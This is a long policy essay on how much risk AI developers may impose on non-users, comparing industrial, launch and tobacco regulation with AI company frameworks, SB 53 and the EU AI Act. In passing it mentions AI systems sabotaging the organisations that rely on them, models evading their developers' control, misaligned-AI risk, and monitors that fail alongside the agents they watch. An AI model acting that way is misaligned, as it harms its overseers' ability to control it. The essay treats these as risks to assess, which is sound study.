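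A developer that treats 1 in 10,000 as a target has misunderstood HSE's rule. HSE warns against applying its limits rigidly and adds that "these limits rarely bite". It derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries keep risks well below them. HSE also acts on risks that are far below the limits. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, and their tenants were often young people. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

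HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements were made.

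The office agent's 1-in-1,000 chance of shutting down a region's hospitals would be five times this limit if the shutdown killed 50 people. This risk would add only 0.05 expected deaths a year to the 2 from scattered mistakes, so a developer looking only at the total would hardly notice it. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, but it can still be used to identify a danger that the other limits miss.

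American launch companies work under numerical limits that look stricter, set out in section 450.101 of the federal aviation and space regulations (eCFR, *Safety criteria*). Here, a casualty means a death or serious injury.

| | General public | Staff of neighbouring operations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties per launch | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Chance that any one person becomes a casualty, per launch | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

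A launch must meet both the collective and the individual limits. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the same two figures for the public. Its reasons included keeping launch risk to a reasonable fraction of the risk other transport imposes on third parties, and expecting no public casualties for many years.

The limits apply to each launch, so the risk to people near a busy site adds up. Someone exposed to the maximum individual risk from 100 launches in a year would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year, close to HSE's upper limit for deaths.

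The choice of unit matters even more for software. If a year of the office agent's use counted as one launch, its 20 serious harms would be 200,000 times the collective limit. If each of its 2 billion tasks counted as a launch, the expected rate would be one serious harm per 100 million launches, far below the limit. A developer that sets a limit per task should therefore also set one per year, or the permitted harm will grow with sales.

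Launch companies must also plan for unlikely failures. One way to comply is to show that a foreseeable failure, if it occurred, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. Another is to have a system that can abort the flight. For the hospital shutdown, a developer could similarly ask whether anyone could stop the agent in time if it started to fail everywhere at once.

### One total for users and nonusers

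American tobacco law counts risks and benefits to users and non-users in a single total. Before restricting the sale or advertising of a tobacco product, the government must find that the restriction is appropriate for the protection of public health. According to the text on govinfo, it must consider risks and benefits to the population as a whole, "including users and nonusers". It must also consider whether the restriction will lead more people to quit and whether it will lead more to start.

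*What Is Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health*, a 2020 legal analysis, concludes that whether a measure meets this standard depends only on its net effect on the nation's health. On this reading, the Food and Drug Administration may consider non-health effects or effects on a particular group when it decides what action to take, but not when it decides whether the measure meets the standard.

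Leaving out money makes the test harder for the office agent to pass, because the $300 million of time it saves would no longer count. If human assistants would have caused 15 serious harms a year, one in ten of them a death, the agent adds half a death a year and fails unless it improves somebody's health.

But suppose the agent also reminds users to take their medicine, and this saves three lives a year. It would now pass, even if everyone it killed was a non-user from the same group of 20,000 patients. Including non-users in the total means that harm to them is counted, but it doesn't limit how much harm the agent can do to them.

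In tobacco law, much of the concern about "nonusers" is that teenagers might take up smoking. The office agent can harm patients without their becoming users, so they are more like people who breathe secondhand smoke.

### Voluntary and involuntary risks

The usual argument for giving extra weight to harm to non-users is that people accept much larger risks when they choose them. The figure most often cited, 1,000 times larger, comes from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he looked for the balance between risk and benefit that American society had already reached by trial and error.

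Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for a range of activities, and the benefit of each in dollars per person. He plotted voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, separately from involuntary ones. Comparing the two at the same level of benefit, he suggested that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

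In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted curves to the same data and found that risk rose with about the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. Curves that rise at such different rates eventually cross, so no single ratio separates them.

Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. With so few points, moving one changes the whole curve. Otway and Cohen noted that Starr had included proper caveats, but that people who cited him often left them out.

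Accident records also can't show that people approved of the risks they ran. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought existing risks were too high, which undermines the assumption that society had settled on levels it found acceptable. They wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, but familiarity, control and the potential for catastrophe also affected their answers. So some of the difference that Starr attributed to choice may come from these other features.

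Someone deciding on a release can keep the distinction without using a weight of 1,000. At that weight, the office agent would need $100 billion of benefits to justify its $100 million of harm, and very little software would pass. The regulators described above use much smaller ratios. HSE allows workers ten times the individual risk it allows the public. The launch rules also allow staff at neighbouring operations ten times the individual risk allowed for the public, but only twice the collective risk.

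These ratios are a guide to how much the caps for different groups might differ, not weights on harm. Whether someone chose a risk is also often a matter of degree. Workers have pay, training and some choice of employer, while a user of the office agent may be a clerk whose boss installed it.

### Proposals for AI

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, no leading AI company seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Companies instead used capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets such a limit directly, for example by requiring that a release raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a stated number of percentage points.

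They recommended that a company first choose the risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it and which safeguards would bring it back down. The company would base its day-to-day decisions mostly on the capabilities, because those are easier to measure, and would use the risk threshold to inform those decisions but not to determine them.

Stating the limit in expected deaths or dollars lost helps non-users because it makes different risks comparable. Two capability thresholds, one for hacking and one for persuasion, might protect people to very different degrees without anybody noticing. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

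A developer could still get around the limit by splitting the risk into narrow categories and applying the full limit to each. Launch regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. When they replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, the total risk allowed stayed about the same. If the office agent has separate limits for patients, tenants and job applicants, someone has to add them up to find the total risk allowed.

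*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) later proposed that a limit should eventually combine probability and severity. Its example is a maximum 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is a useful illustration of the format but a very loose limit. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is about 65%. For comparison, American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

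*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the example of medical devices. American regulators combine the chance that a device malfunctions, the chance that the malfunction harms a patient and the number of patients exposed. A developer needs much the same quantities to estimate harm from the office agent.

Companies' practices have changed less than the proposals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 7% for setting a risk tolerance because its document didn't explicitly state one, and recommended stating a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies still mostly use capability thresholds and increasingly rely on marginal risk, which they measure against different baselines.

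How much risk a model appears to add can depend heavily on the baseline. A developer may compare its model with no AI at all, with its own last model or with a rival's. If every company uses its rivals' models as the baseline, each release can appear to add little risk while the total risk to non-users keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies would then behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to.

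*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) objects to another common baseline, average human performance. Writing mainly about military systems, Khlaaf and West argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This matters outside the military too. The office agent might make fewer mistakes overall than human assistants but concentrate them on insulin patients, where a human assistant would have known not to cancel. The comparison with humans is still worth making, because blocking a safer agent would hurt people, but it can't replace a limit on the risk any one group has to bear.

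Their larger complaint is about who sets the limit. In their account, Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept, but AI companies now do both. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit, though they want companies to start experimenting with limits in the meantime. A company that does so should publish its limit before it estimates the risk, so that outsiders can at least see whether it changed the limit afterward.

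### What risk the public will accept

If the public should influence the limit, surveys are one way to learn what risks people would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Michael Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. Of these, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

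That last answer is hard to explain if people simply add up expected benefits. Take someone with 40 years left to live, and assume that the catastrophe would kill her at once:

Expected gain: 99% × 20 years = 19.8 years

Expected loss: 1% × 40 years = 0.4 years

She would gain about 50 times as much as she risked, before counting the climate. Respondents may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, or cared about people who would never be born if a catastrophe happened. But many probably think some risks are wrong to run almost regardless of the benefit, which is the idea behind a cap. The other half didn't refuse, so the survey hardly shows a consensus on 1%.

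The figure of 4,000 in the title is less useful. Noetel compares expert forecasts of AI catastrophe with aviation deaths and arrives at the equivalent of five Dreamliners crashing every day. But aviation deaths happen every year, while the AI figure spreads a small chance of one enormous disaster evenly over time. The standard that AI should be as safe as flying also doesn't give a developer a numerical limit, because an AI release, unlike a flight, has no clear beginning and end.

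Expert estimates still suggest a wide gap. The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 risks, even assuming pragmatic safeguards, and above 10% for five of them, including weapons and cyberattacks. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the period as 2025 to 2030. A 5% chance over that period is roughly 1% a year, about 50 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. However, the experts were judging AI as a whole, while HSE's limit is for a single site, so no single release is responsible for the entire difference.

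### Whether AI risks are too uncertain for numbers

Everything so far assumes that a developer can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of doing so as the main weakness of risk thresholds. Past incidents provide little data, nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and the worst outcomes may be ones that nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

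How much this matters depends on how close the estimate is to the limit. The office agent's range ran from 0.2 to 20 deaths a year. Compared with HSE's boundaries, with all the deaths falling in the smaller group in the second row, it looks like this:

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 million people | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5 million |
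| 20,000 insulin patients | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

For the average person, a hundredfold uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because even the high estimate is below 1 in a million. It does matter for the insulin patients, because the low estimate is well below the upper limit and the high estimate is ten times the limit. But this problem is confined to one group and one kind of task, so the developer knows what to investigate.

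A developer also needs a rule for what to do while its risk estimates are uncertain. If the rule treats uncertain risks as low, the developer does better by not investigating them. Launch companies, by contrast, must use a statistically valid risk analysis whose results either match past accidents and tests or are more conservative. By the same standard, the office agent's developer would use the high estimate of the risk to the insulin patients until it had evidence for a lower one. This will sometimes keep a safe product away from people, but the developer can end the delay by doing the research.

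Regulators don't insist on confirming a risk limit by direct testing. One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and no manufacturer tests an aircraft for that long. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts and the number of backups. The objection that a limit can't be verified is stronger for AI, because its parts have no comparable record and a model that monitors an agent may fail for the same reason as the agent.

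A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or dividing a scenario into stages and having different people estimate each one. For a biological attack, the stages might run from having the idea to releasing the agent. Dividing the scenario makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for the desired answer, but small biases multiply. If five assessors each halve their estimate to please the company, the final probability is 1/32 of what it should be. A regulator would need to check the estimate for each stage as well as the result.

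Risk estimates are least reliable for catastrophes without precedent. Noetel reports estimates of catastrophic risk from AI researchers and company leaders that run from 2% to 25%. Even 2% spread over the rest of the century would be about 1 in 3,700 a year, which is above HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. Someone who trusts the lowest figure therefore can't use the disagreement as a reason to proceed. It is harder to judge a particular release when one expert puts the added risk at one in a billion and another at one in a hundred. The average is about one in 200, almost entirely because of the second expert's estimate.

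A capability threshold may then be the more practical rule, since experts who disagree about the probability of harm can still agree on whether a model can design a virus. But whoever decides that such a model is safe enough to release with a given set of safeguards still accepts some chance that the safeguards will fail. Writing down even a rough range for that chance lets other people challenge it.

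## How company frameworks and the law count non-users

The largest AI developers publish documents describing how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Someone reading them on behalf of the home-care patient needs to find out whether harm to her can affect a release decision and, if so, how large that harm must be.

### Anthropic's move from a limit to a total

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included something close to a cap on risk, a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company aims to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

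The world at large includes non-users, so a stranger's death counts as much as a customer's. But this approach uses the plain total from the previous section, so a large enough gain for other people can outweigh any harm to the patient.

Harm to her must also be part of a catastrophic risk for the policy to apply. Anthropic uses that term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy sets no general death-toll threshold, but its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. The office agent's 20 serious harms a year would fall far below that level, as would a single accident that killed 60 people.

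The policy names four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power. Most of the potential victims are non-users, since an engineered pandemic would kill people whether or not they had ever used Claude. The policy therefore mostly protects non-users, but only against the worst events.

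Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which it calls a risk-benefit determination. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report.

The determination covers the company's models together. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require a new comparison with the benefits. Anthropic can therefore release a model before anyone has published the benefits expected from that particular release.

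### How the Risk Reports made the comparison

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates each threat in words, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new weapons. Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

Some of the benefits Anthropic counts come from its products. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its literature-search tools in the previous 28 days. It also counts safety methods that other companies can copy, advice to policymakers and published research on AI's effects. It tried to include only what it adds beyond the industry as a whole.

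Many of these benefits reach non-users. For example, a better way of training models to behave well protects strangers as much as customers. But the benefits come from Anthropic's being a leading company, and most of them would survive a month's delay to one model. Counting them in full in favour of every release is a milder version of the voice-cloner seller's argument that the grandmother benefits from modern medicine. Anthropic could reply that repeated delays would eventually make it lose its leading position. That may be true, but one delay would account for only part of that loss, and the report does not estimate how much.

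Anthropic concedes that it may be speeding up other developers, who can train their models on Claude's outputs, learn from leaks, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that the business can make money. The company couldn't tell whether this acceleration raises or lowers risk overall, so it mentioned the acceleration only as a caveat to its conclusion. Its comparison of harms and benefits therefore left out what may be its largest effect on non-users.

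The report also shows that weighing total harms against total benefits can leave a risk in place. Anthropic had aimed its strongest filters at known weapons. Extending them to every request that might help with new weapons could obstruct useful biology, and the company was unsure whether reducing the risk to a very low level would justify that harm to society. Under a cap on risk, avoiding that harm would not have been a reason to exceed the limit.

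In its second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It still concluded that its models pass the cost-benefit test, though Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) notes that this could change as systems become more capable.

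The blogger thezvi gives the fullest outside account in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The benefits Anthropic counted this time included delaying the wide release of a model with strong hacking abilities, holding to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting state safety laws and publishing information about its own risks. The blogger thinks these benefits have some merit, but that Anthropic can't be objective about whether they outweigh the harm of pushing AI forward.

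The August report does include some figures for new biological weapons. As thezvi describes them, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. For one group, that gives:

Low: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000 per decade

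High: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500 per decade

With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, matching the overall range thezvi reports. The high end is about 0.2% a year. That is ten times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and this weapon could kill millions. The blogger thinks several of the inputs are too low. These figures cover the whole threat, but a release decision depends on how much Claude adds to it.

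### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

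Anthropic then planned changes to the section. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) also found several weak points in the reasoning of a related report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

These reviews tested whether Anthropic had estimated particular risks well. A reviewer could endorse every estimate without considering whether the benefits justify exposing people to risks they never agreed to. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to understand dangerous capabilities and to have no financial interest in the company, but it doesn't require any of them to represent the people at risk.

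Outside review is also optional in most cases. It is required if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report omits information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request a review too, but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

One disclosure in that report shows why an outsider would want to check more than the reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the lapse, which lasted eleven months. An estimate of residual risk that assumed working filters would have been wrong for all of those chats. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapse, since nobody outside the company was likely to discover it.

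### OpenAI's test for the remaining risk

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers much smaller disasters than its 2025 Preparedness Framework because OpenAI wrote it partly to satisfy new laws. The new framework covers severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

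To decide whether to deploy a model, OpenAI first works out which tier of dangerous capability the model has reached. It then considers the scale and probability of harm that could still happen despite safeguards, and allows a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

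OpenAI has also treated some models as having reached a tier because its tests couldn't rule out that they had. This resembles the earlier rule that the office agent's developer should use its high estimate of an uncertain risk.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, this test doesn't mention benefits, so a model's usefulness doesn't excuse a residual risk above the acceptable level. In that respect the test is a cap, but OpenAI doesn't state a number for it. The tiers describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, not how likely anyone is to die. Two careful people could apply the framework to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions, and an outsider couldn't show that either had broken it.

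The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes influence campaigns and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing before it. This is reasonable because a real campaign depends on accounts, money and an audience, which a laboratory can't easily reproduce. But monitoring can only detect a campaign after it has started, so the first people it manipulates are harmed before it is detected. Monitoring also relies on what OpenAI can observe of its users, while the people they are trying to influence may be on another company's platform.

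In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How much this helps non-users will depend on what the company chooses to argue. For example, the claim that "the agent is safe for office work" doesn't cover them, but a reviewer could challenge the claim that "the agent causes no more than one death a year among home-care patients."

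### Sixty deaths in one incident or in sixty

Suppose the office agent is used so widely that it causes 60 deaths a year. If all 60 people die in one night because it shuts down a hospital network, the toll passes OpenAI's 50-death threshold. If it instead cancels one home-care visit in each of 60 towns, each death is a separate incident far below the threshold, even if this continues for ten years and 600 people die.

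Financial losses work the same way. If fraudsters use a voice cloner to take $3,000 from each of 400,000 people, they steal $1.2 billion in total, but the largest single incident is $3,000.

The phrase "single incident" is also unclear. A faulty update might cause the agent to cancel visits for a month before anyone notices. That could be one incident with 60 victims or 60 incidents with a common cause. OpenAI's framework doesn't settle the question, and a developer would have a reason to prefer the reading that keeps the harm below the threshold.

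The figures of 50 people and $1 billion also appear in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The law includes serious injuries as well as deaths, but it counts harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An agent that disables a hospital through an ordinary mistake may meet none of these conditions.

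| Harm caused by an agent | Over OpenAI's 50-death mark? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks a hospital network on its own, and 60 patients die | Yes | Yes |
| The same attack seriously injures 60 patients, and none die | No | Yes |
| It disables the network by mistake, and 60 patients die | Yes | Probably not |
| It cancels 60 separate care visits, and 60 patients die | No | No |

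OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", so it could treat a harm below them as severe. But the framework does not require it to do so when deaths accumulate.

There is a reasonable case for treating single disasters separately, as HSE does. When harms are scattered, a developer has a chance to notice the first few and correct the fault, which may be impossible in a catastrophe. Anthropic also argues that concentrating on a few threats produces better safeguards than spreading the same effort across many.

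The argument about correcting faults depends on the developer hearing about the first few deaths, but non-users seldom have a way to report them. HSE also combines its rule for disasters with a limit on each person's risk of death, which is 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. The company frameworks have a similar rule for disasters but no limit on individual risk. A developer could add one in a single sentence, such as "no identifiable group of non-users may face more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death in a year".

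### Google DeepMind, xAI and the grades

Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The third version, from September 2025, added a level for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause harm on a severe scale. This is more definite than OpenAI's treatment of manipulation, although a single fraud against one person would still fall far below the threshold. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company needs a safety case before general release. Like OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's states no maximum probability of harm.

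xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 does contain numbers, but they are poor ones. The company would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on a benchmark for honesty, and one that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. Outsiders can check these limits more easily than a phrase like "acceptable levels". But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and neither figure indicates how many people the model might hurt.

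*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other dangerous industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one company scored 7% for its risk tolerance. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated a quantitative limit on risk.

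The study came out before Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's new framework. It also graded documents, so a company could have scored badly despite being careful in practice, or scored well without following its own documents. Still, if a framework states no limit, non-users have nothing to hold the company to.

### Marginal risk as a justification

Anthropic considers marginal risk, the risk a release adds, when comparing itself with other developers. Its own systems may add less risk if rival systems pose similar risks anyway. If Anthropic judges that the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and goes ahead partly because of this comparison, it must describe its rivals' capabilities and safeguards in its Risk Report and explain how they affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage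 regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. If the decision depends on it to a lesser degree, only the extra disclosure applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and is also one of the two executives who would otherwise make the final decision. Requiring the extra approval whenever the company relies on marginal risk would remove that conflict of interest. In February Anthropic rated all four threats low or very low in absolute terms, so its conclusion didn't depend on marginal risk.

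An invented example shows why the comparison is useful and how a company can abuse it. Suppose five developers sell models that help people commit violent crimes, and together the models lead to 100 deaths a year. If one developer withdrew, nearly all of its dangerous customers would switch to the other four, and deaths would fall to 99.

Marginal risk of each developer: 100 − 99 = 1 death a year

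All five marginal risks added together: 5 × 1 = 5 deaths a year

Deaths prevented if all five withdrew: 100 a year

Each developer can truthfully claim to add one death. The other 95 appear in nobody's figures.

The marginal figure is still the right one for a developer that wants to know what its own withdrawal would achieve. Withdrawing would save one life and lose whatever good the company does. If its customers moved to a more careless rival, total deaths might rise. This collective action problem led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the problem is real. They reacted badly to the change at first but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than retaining a commitment the company wouldn't honour. The old policy had an escape clause for cases where rivals lacked similar safeguards, which gave Anthropic a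 reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

The figure of one death is right only if the other four developers would behave the same way whatever the first one did. Anthropic's own caveat about acceleration suggests otherwise. If the first developer's release also led rivals to sell more dangerous models sooner, causing 4 more deaths a year, its true marginal risk would be 5 deaths. Restraint can also influence rivals. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted collective action. They also worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken their own commitments.

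A single company could start such a slide. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and say publicly that it was making the adjustment. If several companies have clauses like this, the least careful developer influences everyone's standards.

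The comparison with rivals' models also doesn't address the victim's complaint. If two people each start a fire big enough to destroy a house, American courts commonly hold both of them liable, even though each can show that the house would have burned down anyway. Someone injured with the help of one company's model has a similar complaint against that company, even if a rival's model would have given the same help.

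Anthropic partly answers these objections by reporting a second measure, the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the example, that figure would be 100 deaths for each of the five companies. A developer that published both numbers could still argue for releasing its model, but it couldn't use its marginal risk of 1 to suggest that the situation was safe.

Using a fixed baseline is another way to keep the total from being overlooked. OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices meaningful help with weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new weapons. With a fixed baseline, a model can't look harmless just because a rival released a similar one last month. But a fixed baseline exaggerates what one release changes, so it is better for judging how dangerous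 a model is than for judging what withdrawing it would achieve.

The marginal argument does not hold when a company has no close rival. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, it commits to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed. The commitment lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

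### Company rules for smaller harms

Companies rely on other documents for harms below the catastrophic level. Anthropic also assesses risks such as discrimination, harm to children and interference with elections. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Neither is among the four threats in Anthropic's main policy, and thezvi thinks it is odd to leave out cyberattacks.

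Usage policies forbid customers from doing certain things to other people. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban fraud, harassment and sexual images of people who haven't consented. These rules protect the grandmother if the company catches the fraudster. They don't help the home-care patient, because the customer whose agent cancels her visit hasn't broken any rule.

System cards report how models behave in tests. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covers requests related to the usage policy, the wellbeing of users, and bias. Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and it released the model with that finding in the card. Publishing the result was useful, but no rule connected it to the release decision, so it couldn't block the release. Much of this testing also concerns users rather than non-users.

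Rules for model behaviour come closest to protecting non-users as individuals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should act and why, tells it to weigh how likely, severe, reversible and widespread a harm is, how vulnerable the people involved are, and whether they consented. When Claude works for one person, it should still be honest and considerate towards the others it deals with. The constitution also tells Claude to imagine everyone who might send a given request. Claude should refuse some dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people, but it can answer others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer would do little harm.

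If Claude followed these instructions perfectly, the office agent would check before cancelling a visit that a patient needs for her insulin. But the instructions guide a model in use. The company still has to decide how often a model may fail to follow them and still be released, and its published documents don't set that limit for harm to non-users.

### What the law requires for affected people

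The European Union's AI Act defines harm more broadly than the company frameworks do. For the most capable general-purpose models, systemic risk under the Act includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, so a developer could treat thousands of scattered injuries from one widely used model as a systemic risk.

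The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is narrower in practice. Signatories must assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists, which are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must also look for others. They must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and must not proceed if a risk exceeds it, but they choose that level themselves. The entry on manipulation concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so it wouldn't cover a phone scam against one grandmother.

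Smaller harms are addressed after release, through incident reports. If a signatory learns that its model may have been involved in someone's death, it must report this within 10 days. It has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health or an infringement of fundamental rights. These rules apply whether or not the victim was a user.

SB 53 similarly has two levels. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Separately, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, including any loss of control over a model that causes a death or bodily injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, so non-users have a way to report harm that most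 companies' feedback buttons don't give them. But the 50-person threshold determines which risks the developer has to consider beforehand.

Only the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment requires anyone to identify the affected people in advance. Under Article 27, certain organisations must carry one out before they start using a high-risk AI system. They have to describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system
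- which categories of people and groups it is likely to affect
- what harm those people could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

The assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act resembles the first steps of an ethical risk analysis. It must cover harms to non-users, even those that fall short of 50 deaths in a single incident. The organisation must send the results to a regulator, but Article 27 sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but the Act doesn't require it.

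The duty also applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. A public housing agency that used an AI system to rank applicants would have to assess the effect on them. A private employer that used an AI interviewer generally would not have to do this. It would still have to tell applicants about the system, and a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

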